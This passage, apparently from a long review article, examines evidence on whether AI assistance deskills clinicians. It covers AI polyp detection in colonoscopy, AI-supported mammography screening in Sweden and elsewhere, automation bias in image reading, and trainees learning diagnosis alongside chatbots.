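In one of three letters the journal printed about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it may have measured "skill reallocation" and not harm. They reason that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn to others, such as exposing the whole lining or judging which growths matter. This is the hopeful account applied to a single procedure. It predicts better results with the AI on, because doctors who focus more on exposing the lining should give the software more to find. The Polish detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, which shows no sign of that improvement.

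Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, make nearly the opposite prediction in their letter. They read Troya's experiment as evidence that endoscopists start looking for the software's marks instead of polyps. They worry most about trainees, who may never develop the search pattern of a good endoscopist, and about sessile serrated lesions. These are flat growths that can also lead to cancer, but the adenoma detection rate doesn't include them. Kyle Lam also raised the effect on less experienced endoscopists in a separate letter.

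In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating, agree that evidence on trainees is scarce, and accept that skill loss could be greater for serrated lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They want trials with carefully chosen control groups to test whether the effect is real.

### Three years in Japan

The main opposing evidence is *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). From January 2021 to December 2023, one Japanese hospital put the software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked endoscopists' detection with a running score that shows whether a doctor's results are improving or declining.

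In colonoscopies without AI, endoscopists whose detection rate was 25% or higher before the software was introduced kept improving, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change. Both groups improved with AI. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unassisted detection did not decline over the three years.

An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes this as the first robust evidence that the software doesn't deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the study took place at a single centre and that developers of the software were on the research team. But it wrongly says the Polish study found the decline especially among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 endoscopists in that study were very experienced.

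Like the Polish study, the Japanese study had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked throughout without the software. Doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons, which would hide a modest loss of skill. The low detectors also weaken the hopeful reading, because three years of seeing the software point out polyps brought no measurable improvement in their ability to find polyps themselves.

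In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that, oddly, endoscopists in the Japanese data found a higher rate of invasive cancer without AI (1.8%) than with it (0.7%), and more large and high-grade adenomas. They suggest that the software draws endoscopists' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers are small, that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm and so endoscopists hardly needed software to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching had missed. The counts in the reply make the difference look less worrying. There were 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, which is 1.3% and 0.7% of patients. The figure of 1.8% fits only if it is a share of the growths found, not of the patients.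 If so, software that finds many extra small polyps will lower the share that are dangerous, even if it misses nothing. The numbers of high-grade adenomas were similar, with 79 without AI and 72 with it.

The gap in cancers remains. If the team is right that it arose because matching failed to make the patients alike, the reassuring result about skill is also less secure.

### Taking the software away in Norway

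*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial designed to test skill directly. Thirteen endoscopists at three clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, all working first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial and six had done more. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure includes serrated lesions and doesn't need a laboratory result.

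| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with the software on but lost most of the gain when it was turned off, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last. Their final detection rate of 36.3% was higher than their starting rate, but the three who did the fewest procedures in the last phase had all started with below-average rates, so the better detectors counted for more. In a model that allows for differences between endoscopists, the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The model does not adjust for the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes raise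 detection, so the endoscopists may have ended up slightly worse at finding polyps than when they started.

Among the experienced endoscopists, the software made no detectable difference while it was on or afterwards. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the bottom of that range, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial makes a loss nearly as large as the Polish one unlikely but doesn't exclude it. Three of the six endoscopists got better and three got worse.

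Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when they were measured, while the Norwegians had stopped, and a habit of relying on the software might disappear once endoscopists stop using it. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers, so he is partly explaining a difference between his own studies. Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software and may not have relied on it much. The trial also had no group that never used AI, and it ran for more than three years.

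Of the three studies, the Norwegian trial is the best evidence on lasting loss of skill among endoscopists, because only it measured them after the software was removed. It suggests little or no such loss. The Polish result may still indicate a temporary loss of attention among endoscopists who keep switching between working with and without AI, which is how many hospitals will use it.

### Trainees

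Trainees find more adenomas with the software on, according to an October 2026 meta-analysis of randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. In a separate trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, junior endoscopists benefited even at centres where detection was already high. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny. These trials measured performance with the software on, so they do not show whether the trainees learned anything.

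The Norwegian result for less experienced endoscopists is mildly worrying. On average they had been in the study about 17 months longer in the last phase than in the first, but their detection without AI was about the same after adjusting for differences between endoscopists. This could be never-skilling, if the software did the spotting that would have taught them. They may instead have already reached their plateau. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven Norwegian endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so we can't tell from this trial which explanation is right.

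Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Doctors who had trained with the software later scored better on quality measures in their independent work than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study had only six endoscopists, and differences in talent between them could easily produce such a result.

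The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues), asks that clinicians have basic competence in ordinary endoscopy before using AI, and 93% of the voting experts agreed. It makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI. Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, would rather not withhold AI from trainees. They compare it to a device that shows the position of the tube inside the body, which trainees learned to combine with what they felt and saw, and could manage without. The comparison supports their case only if the same is shown to be true of AI polyp detection.

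### Did the earlier trials flatter the software?

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI. In these trials, the same endoscopists often do both the assisted colonoscopies and the unassisted ones used for comparison. If using AI makes them worse without it, the comparison group does worse than ordinary practice, and the software looks better than it is. At the Polish centres, a trial that began in December 2021 would have reported a rise in the detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3% with AI, although the rate had been 28.4% before AI was introduced.

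Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used AI. A large American study avoids the problem because its comparison hospitals did not have the software. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers 334,200 colonoscopies in the Veterans Health Administration, the public health system for US military veterans. The health system installed the software at 42 randomly chosen facilities between October 2022 and February 2023, and 97 others served as the comparison group.

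Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher with the software available. The benefit is therefore real and doesn't depend on a weakened comparison group. It is about 5 percentage points, compared with 8 in the meta-analysis, as Mori's argument would predict. The difference may also arise because the veterans' facilities started from a higher rate and did not use the software every time.

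Dominitz and colleagues could not measure unassisted performance because they had no record of which colonoscopies used the software. The 54.9% combines procedures with and without it. If endoscopists used it in 80% of procedures and their unassisted rate had stayed at 50.7%, the assisted rate would have been about 56%. If their unassisted rate had instead dropped by 6 points, as in Poland, the assisted rate would have been about 57.5%. Both scenarios are plausible, and the data fit them equally well.

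Dominitz and colleagues therefore call the effect on skill undetermined. About three-quarters of the 124 endoscopists they surveyed used the software in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about over-reliance, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The health system has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities.

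### How often AI must be available to make up for lost skill

Suppose that AI does make endoscopists worse without it. A hospital may still come out ahead if the software is on often enough. Let U0 be the unassisted detection rate before AI, U1 the unassisted rate afterwards, A the rate with AI on, and s the share of colonoscopies with AI on. The hospital's overall rate is then

s × A + (1 − s) × U1

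The hospital breaks even when this equals U0. Subtracting U1 from both sides gives s × (A − U1) = U0 − U1, so the break-even share is

s = (U0 − U1) / (A − U1)

The numerator is the skill lost, and the denominator is what the software adds for an endoscopist who has lost that skill. With the Polish values of 28.4% for U0 and 22.4% for U1, the fraction depends only on A.

| Detection rate with AI on (A) | Where the rate comes from | Break-even share |
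|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | Old Polish rate × 1.21, the ratio in the trials | 6.0 / 12.0 = 50% |
| 32.6% | Old Polish rate, with odds raised by 22% as in the veterans' study | 6.0 / 10.2 = 59% |
| 27.1% | New unassisted Polish rate × 1.21 | 6.0 / 4.7 = 128% |
| 25.3% | Rate that the Polish centres recorded | 6.0 / 2.9 = 207% |

A share above 100% means that even a hospital that used the software in every procedure would find fewer adenomas than before. The first and third rows use the same ratio from the same trials and differ only in whether the software's gain is applied to the old skill or the reduced one. That difference alone determines whether buying the software makes sense. After the introduction, the Polish centres used AI in 53% of procedures, and their overall detection rate was 24.0%.

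The formula isn't needed for the veterans' facilities, because their overall rate is known. That rate rose, so they used the software often enough to make up for any loss of unassisted skill.

The calculation treats U1 as fixed, although endoscopists who use AI more may lose more skill. It also counts a tiny adenoma the same as a dangerous one. In the trials in Zhou's meta-analysis, the share of patients with advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7% with AI. A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, reports that endoscopists with AI also remove 11 to 39% more growths that turn out to be harmless, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths with AI. More encouragingly, GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of American health records in which cancers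 appearing between colonoscopies were nearly half as common with AI as in earlier practice. Other improvements in colonoscopy since that earlier period may have contributed.

### How much endoscopists trust the software

AI polyp detection can't erode the skills of endoscopists who ignore it. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used the software in a trial. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert, even for tiny growths that probably didn't matter. Mid-career endoscopists used the software as a safety net and learned to ignore false alarms. Most late-career endoscopists found it distracting and stopped using it, though several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved. None of the 13 relied on it alone.

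If this pattern holds more widely, the endoscopists in the Polish study should have been among the least likely to rely on the software, which is a reason to doubt that reliance caused their decline. But the Polish system switched itself on, so these doctors did not have the choice that the Canadians had. The veterans' study also fits poorly with Barkun's account, because the benefit there did not vary with years of experience. Thirteen interviews can suggest a pattern but not show how common it is.

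Barkun and colleagues think trials and ordinary practice differ partly because trial protocols keep endoscopists using the software, while in ordinary practice they can choose whether to use it. That choice is part of an endoscopist's clinical autonomy, and the late-career doctors exercised it. A hospital that has worked out its break-even share has a reason to take the choice away.

### Regular procedures without AI

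Several researchers want endoscopists to keep practising with the software off. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose periodic sessions without AI for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues would also schedule such sessions for practising doctors, in routine work or simulation, and would audit performance with and without AI separately. Barkun and colleagues suggest that early-career endoscopists practise both with and without AI. The European society recommends monitoring detection before, during and after a hospital introduces AI. It says a period without the software may be necessary to see its effect on skill, and that hospitals could withdraw it if they find harm.

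If endoscopists find adenomas in 34.4% of colonoscopies with AI and 28.4% without it, they miss adenomas in about six more patients for every 100 colonoscopies done without AI. Simulation avoids these misses, though endoscopists may concentrate harder in a simulator than during a busy clinic.

It is also unclear whether AI-free procedures protect skill. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI in 47% of their procedures after AI was introduced, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unassisted detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, regular practice without AI was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also worked with and without AI, and their performance did not decline.

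Separate audits would help to settle the matter only if they were large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 820 from after. No individual endoscopist could do that many in a reasonable time. The veterans' health system does about 240,000 colonoscopies a year in some 155 units, or roughly 1,550 per unit. If one in ten, chosen at random, were done without AI, a single unit would take more than five years to reach 820. All the units together would do 24,000 in a year, enough to detect a fall of less than two percentage points.

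## AI in place of the second reader in Swedish breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, AI has taken over part of a doctor's job, whereas polyp detection software leaves the endoscopist to carry out the whole colonoscopy. Two radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) traditionally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). With AI, most mammograms get only one reader.

### Double reading and the new rule

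Sweden regularly invites women between 40 and 74 for a mammogram. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes the traditional procedure at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists each look at four images, two of each breast, and decide whether anything seems abnormal. If either flags the examination, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to call the woman back for tests. More than 99 women in 100 have no cancer, so most of the work is confirming that nothing is wrong.

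The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), led by the radiologist Kristina Lång at Lund University, removed the second reader for most women. A program called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also marks suspicious areas on the images, but radiologists still decide whom to call back.

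About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. With two readers for the rest, that makes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% recorded in the trial.

The MASAI rule also changes who is responsible for a missed cancer. Low-scoring examinations no longer get a second reader who could catch what the first overlooked, so a radiologist who calls one normal makes the final decision. That radiologist has more clinical autonomy than before but less protection, and the software's score determines which examinations get a second reading.

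### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Sánchez's (2026) review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the detection rates from an earlier report of the same trial.

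| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than reading without AI, defined as no more than a 20% rise in interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result met the criterion narrowly, since the upper limit of 1.18 was just under the allowed 1.20, and the fall could be due to chance.

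The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but less impressive than it looks. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. On these estimates, about one in seven of the extra cancers would have appeared during follow-up, and the rest would have surfaced at a later screening or, in some cases, never. All of them raise the measured sensitivity. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. More encouragingly, the interval cancers after AI-supported screening included fewer aggressive subtypes (43 against 59).

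MASAI did not test how well radiologists read without AI after working with it, so it can't show whether their own skill rose or fell. Comparison with the control group doesn't settle this either. If the same radiologists read for both groups, working with the software may have weakened their reading in the control group too, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected happened in the colonoscopy trials. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* reports that the radiologists had moderate to high experience, so the results may not apply to beginners.

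### What is left for radiologists to read

The images that radiologists no longer read are mostly normal. In a Norwegian cohort, the version of Transpara that MASAI used gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. The table applies that share to 1,000 women, 6.4 of whom have a cancer that screening can find. It counts a cancer twice if two radiologists read the examination.

| Reading | Readings | Readings that show a cancer | Roughly one cancer in every |
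|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 2,000 | 12.8 | 156 readings |
| AI rule, scores 1 to 9 | 900 | 0.8 | 1,100 readings |
| AI rule, score 10 | 200 | 11.1 | 18 readings |
| AI rule, all readings | 1,100 | 12.0 | 92 readings |

The software removes 900 readings, fewer than one of which shows a cancer. Radiologists therefore see almost as many cancers as before, in a little over half the readings. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the software removes the easier work and raises the average expertise that the remaining work requires, as the hopeful account predicts. Trainees have 45% fewer readings to learn from, but nearly all the lost readings are normal, so the loss to their training is smaller than the drop in readings, unless beginners need to see thousands of normal breasts before they can recognise an abnormal one.

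The arrangement is weakest for low-scoring examinations. Their reader goes through more than a thousand on average to find one cancer, knowing that the software has rated them low and that no colleague will also read them. Sánchez notes that human vigilance declines with fatigue and heavy caseloads, and a decline would be hardest to notice in this kind of work.

Reading the high-risk examinations may change radiologists' behaviour in another way. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave three breast radiologists 758 old mammograms without telling them that half came from women with cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it.

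| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that the list was full of cancers and began to flag more. Researchers had calibrated the AI in an earlier study to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening, and it then pulled the study radiologists back towards its own balance between missed cancers and false alarms. With the AI on, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed. They also took 13 seconds per examination instead of 21. Across the two reading positions, they switched from abnormal to normal 168 times and from normal to abnormal six times.

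A MASAI-style rule produces a list in which one woman in 18 has cancer, far fewer than one in two, and specificity in MASAI was identical in the two groups. The effect on recalls in practice is therefore probably small. But a programme that adjusts the software's threshold may also shift radiologists' judgement without giving them any instruction.

### Programmes that have adopted AI reading

Region Värmland has used AI since 2022 so that one radiologist reads its low-risk examinations, according to a customer story from the supplier, Sectra (*AI frees up valuable time for radiologists in a Swedish healthcare region*). Sjödin (2025) listed Skåne, Halland, Jämtland and Västernorrland among the regions that would introduce AI-supported mammography. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lång said that many regions had started by the time of the final MASAI results. Lång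 considers the bar for starting "rather low", since a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems.

Results from other countries are consistent with MASAI's. After Denmark's programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists' reading workload fell by a third. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Unlike MASAI, neither study randomised women, so changes in equipment or differences between radiologists may explain part of the gains.

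In New South Wales, Australia, software now replaces one of the two initial readers for women having their first screening mammogram (Rough, 2026, *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*). A Spanish team had no radiologist read the two-thirds of examinations that the AI classed as low-risk. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but so did the share of women called back (AuntMinnie, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

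All these figures describe radiologists working with the AI on, and they don't show what the radiologists did with the time they saved. In the announcement of the MASAI results, which AJMC quotes, Jessie Gommers said that AI might let radiologists "focus on other clinical tasks" and so shorten waiting times. Andreas Lauritzen, who worked on the Danish study, made a similar point in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Both were expressing reasonable hopes rather than reporting measured results.

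AI would also save only a modest amount of time. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite a study in which a reading took 63 seconds without AI and 72 seconds with it. At those speeds, double reading for a programme that screens 100,000 women would take 3,500 hours, and a MASAI-style rule would take about 2,200. The 1,300 hours saved are less than one radiologist's working year, which would help a short-staffed clinic but wouldn't change anyone's job much.

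### When the software is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the next step in care. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

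| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the top group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got fewer than half of these cases right. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not AI with no AI, so part of the gap may come from the help of the right suggestions. Sánchez also points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a real product would make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Physicians can also rely too much on human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, they did about equally badly whether they believed the same wrong advice came from an AI or from a human expert.

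In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Thomas Dratsch suggests showing the software's confidence level, teaching radiologists how it reaches its results, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these remedies.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared wrong AI advice with no advice by having nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared misleading AI output with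 correct output and likewise found that it affected less experienced residents more. On malignant breast cases, misleading output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy, while the accuracy of residents who had finished a breast imaging rotation held steady. Even when the AI was right, early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category in only 44% of malignant cases, so they also lacked knowledge that AI could not supply.

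A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham studied the opposite error, in which the AI fails to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the experiment, which *Radiology* published in July 2026. Ten screening readers read 60 examinations unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 examinations with cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also paused a little less often and more briefly on these images when using the AI. On examinations where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with the AI.

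This pattern matters more for the MASAI rule than Dratsch's result does. The cancers that the software fails to flag tend to be in low-scoring examinations, which a single radiologist reads. If that radiologist looks less carefully when the software flags nothing, removing the second reader removes the person most likely to notice the cancer. Chen's study had only ten readers, and its 60 examinations contained many more AI errors than a clinic would see. MASAI's results already include the effect of any automation bias among its radiologists, and AI-supported reading still found more cancers in total. The bias may therefore cause radiologists to miss some cancers, but fewer than the software helps them find.

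### Five years with a clot detector

Laboratory experiments last hours, but reliance on AI may take years to develop. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The hospital system introduced the software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

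In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they agreed in about 97% of cases throughout. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the drop could reflect automation bias or radiologists learning how often the AI was right.

Whether 12% is too low depends on how many of the alerts are false. A meta-analysis they cite puts the average sensitivity of such software at 88% and its specificity at 86%. If 15 of every 100 scans show a clot, average software would flag about 13 of them and also about 12 of the 85 scans without one, so a radiologist who rejected only 12% of alerts would be accepting many false ones. The hospital's product may be much more accurate than average, and then 12% could be about right. Sorting the accepted and rejected alerts by whether the patient actually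 had a clot would distinguish learning from bias, because a radiologist who is learning should reject fewer of the correct alerts and no fewer of the false ones.

Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged and others almost none, a difference the averages don't show. Years of experience did not predict how often a radiologist rejected them. Radiologists who opened the AI's preview for about a quarter of alerts agreed with it most often (91%). Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely opened the preview and among those who opened it for nearly half of alerts, perhaps because those who rarely opened it ignored the software and those who opened it most were checking it.

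These radiologists also went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month each to 10.4. The total number of scans rose by only 16%, so the work must have become concentrated among fewer radiologists. Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret the higher volume as a gain in productivity, but a change in how the department assigned the scans could produce the same figures.

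### Why accurate AI may not help a radiologist

Dratsch's radiologists trusted the software too much, but those in a larger experiment gave it too little weight. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists through remote-reading companies to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the image alone, or with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

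The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their answers closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine evidence. It works with odds, so that a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. In logarithms, the model is

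log odds with AI = d × log odds without AI + b × strength of the AI's evidence

A radiologist who gave full weight to both their own assessment and the AI's result would have b and d equal to 1. The estimates were 0.88 for d, the weight on the radiologist's own assessment, and 0.26 for b, the weight on the AI's result. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI returns a result that is nine times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. If that evidence were entirely new, the odds should rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would reach only 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

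Underweighting good advice would make AI less useful, but it couldn't make radiologists less accurate. The harm comes from radiologists behaving as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading. Both are based on the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken much of the AI's information into account. If the AI puts the chance of a condition at 30%, that may be a reason for more concern about an average patient, but for less concern about a patient whose image already worried the radiologist. In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring this overlap moved the radiologist's estimate in the opposite direction from accounting for it, and in those cases AI reduced accuracy.

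Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. When missing a condition is very harmful, the best policy for one common finding sends 51% of cases to a person, mostly unaided. This would also keep radiologists in practice without giving up the benefit of AI, as AI-free colonoscopy sessions do, because the unaided cases would be those in which a person does better alone. But radiologists would lose some autonomy, because the software would determine which cases they saw.

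MASAI's combination of sorting and assistance seems to have done better than the chest X-ray experiment would predict. One reason may be that the chest X-ray program gave radiologists only a probability, while the mammography program marks a place on the image. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can easily check its output, though no trial has tested this directly. The radiologists in the experiment were also new to the tool, and the clot study suggests that radiologists give AI more weight after a year of use. The experiment measured how closely radiologists agreed with experts on two findings, but did not test whether using AI changed what they could do without it.

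### Demand for radiologists since 2016

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "we should stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious that deep learning, the method behind these programs, would outperform them within five years. He was partly right about accuracy, since the chest X-ray program in the experiment dates from 2019 and was more accurate than most of the radiologists who took part.

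The forecast about jobs has been much less accurate. In 2026, Lund University still described breast radiology as short of specialists, and Rough reported that New South Wales faced a looming shortage. The German screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, reports that programmes lack radiologists and that their workload is expected to grow because guidelines now also recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies. Training a breast radiologist takes many years, as Sjödin notes, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice would be short of the radiologists who now read the high-risk examinations.

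Staff shortages are one of the main reasons programmes buy AI software, so shortages alone don't show that AI has increased demand for radiologists. Autor and Thompson's model predicts that if AI removes mainly the easy readings, as it seems to in Sweden, the remaining readers will become more expert and better paid, and a programme will need fewer of them unless it screens more women. If a programme instead follows the Spanish approach and lets the software clear most women by itself, the number of radiologists it needs could fall much further. Comparing pay and unfilled posts between regions that introduced AI reading early and late would show which of these is happening.

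## Medical students and residents who train with AI

The radiologists in the mammography experiments had learned to read images before AI could do it for them, and the most experienced were the least swayed by its errors. Medical students and residents now have AI from the start of their training. LLM chatbots can also help them with almost any diagnosis, whereas an image-reading AI handles one kind of scan.

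### How a trainee learns to diagnose

Trainees learn to diagnose by committing to an answer, hearing from a senior doctor where it went wrong, and repeating this with many patients. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a resident planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. The resident reads the images, examines the patient, settles on a diagnosis, weighs the treatments and proposes a plan before the attending doctor challenges the reasoning.

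On a medical ward, the central exercise is the differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness. Beginners' lists are incomplete, but over many cases trainees build illness scripts, mental patterns of how each disease usually appears, and the right possibilities come to mind sooner.

| Step | Trainee working alone | Trainee who asks a chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
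| Collect the facts | Questions and examines the patient | Does the same |
| Summarise the case | Decides which findings matter | Does the same, or pastes in the whole record |
| Suggest causes | Lists possible diagnoses from memory | Reads the chatbot's list |
| Commit | Chooses a diagnosis and a plan | Accepts or rejects the chatbot's choice |
| Hear the correction | Learns what the list left out | Learns what the chatbot got wrong, if anything |

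A chatbot most completely removes the third step, suggesting causes. It also makes the correction less useful, because a senior doctor who finds a mistake in a chatbot's list learns little about what the trainee knows. In the orthopaedic example, software that names the type of fracture and recommends how to fix it could leave a resident good at checking answers but unable to produce them.

*The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, argues that the mental work shifts rather than vanishes, since the doctor still has to gather the facts and summarise the patient for the AI. This is fair, because deciding which findings belong in a short summary takes judgement. But a trainee can skip that step by pasting in the record, which an AI scribe may have written.

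### The argument for never-skilling

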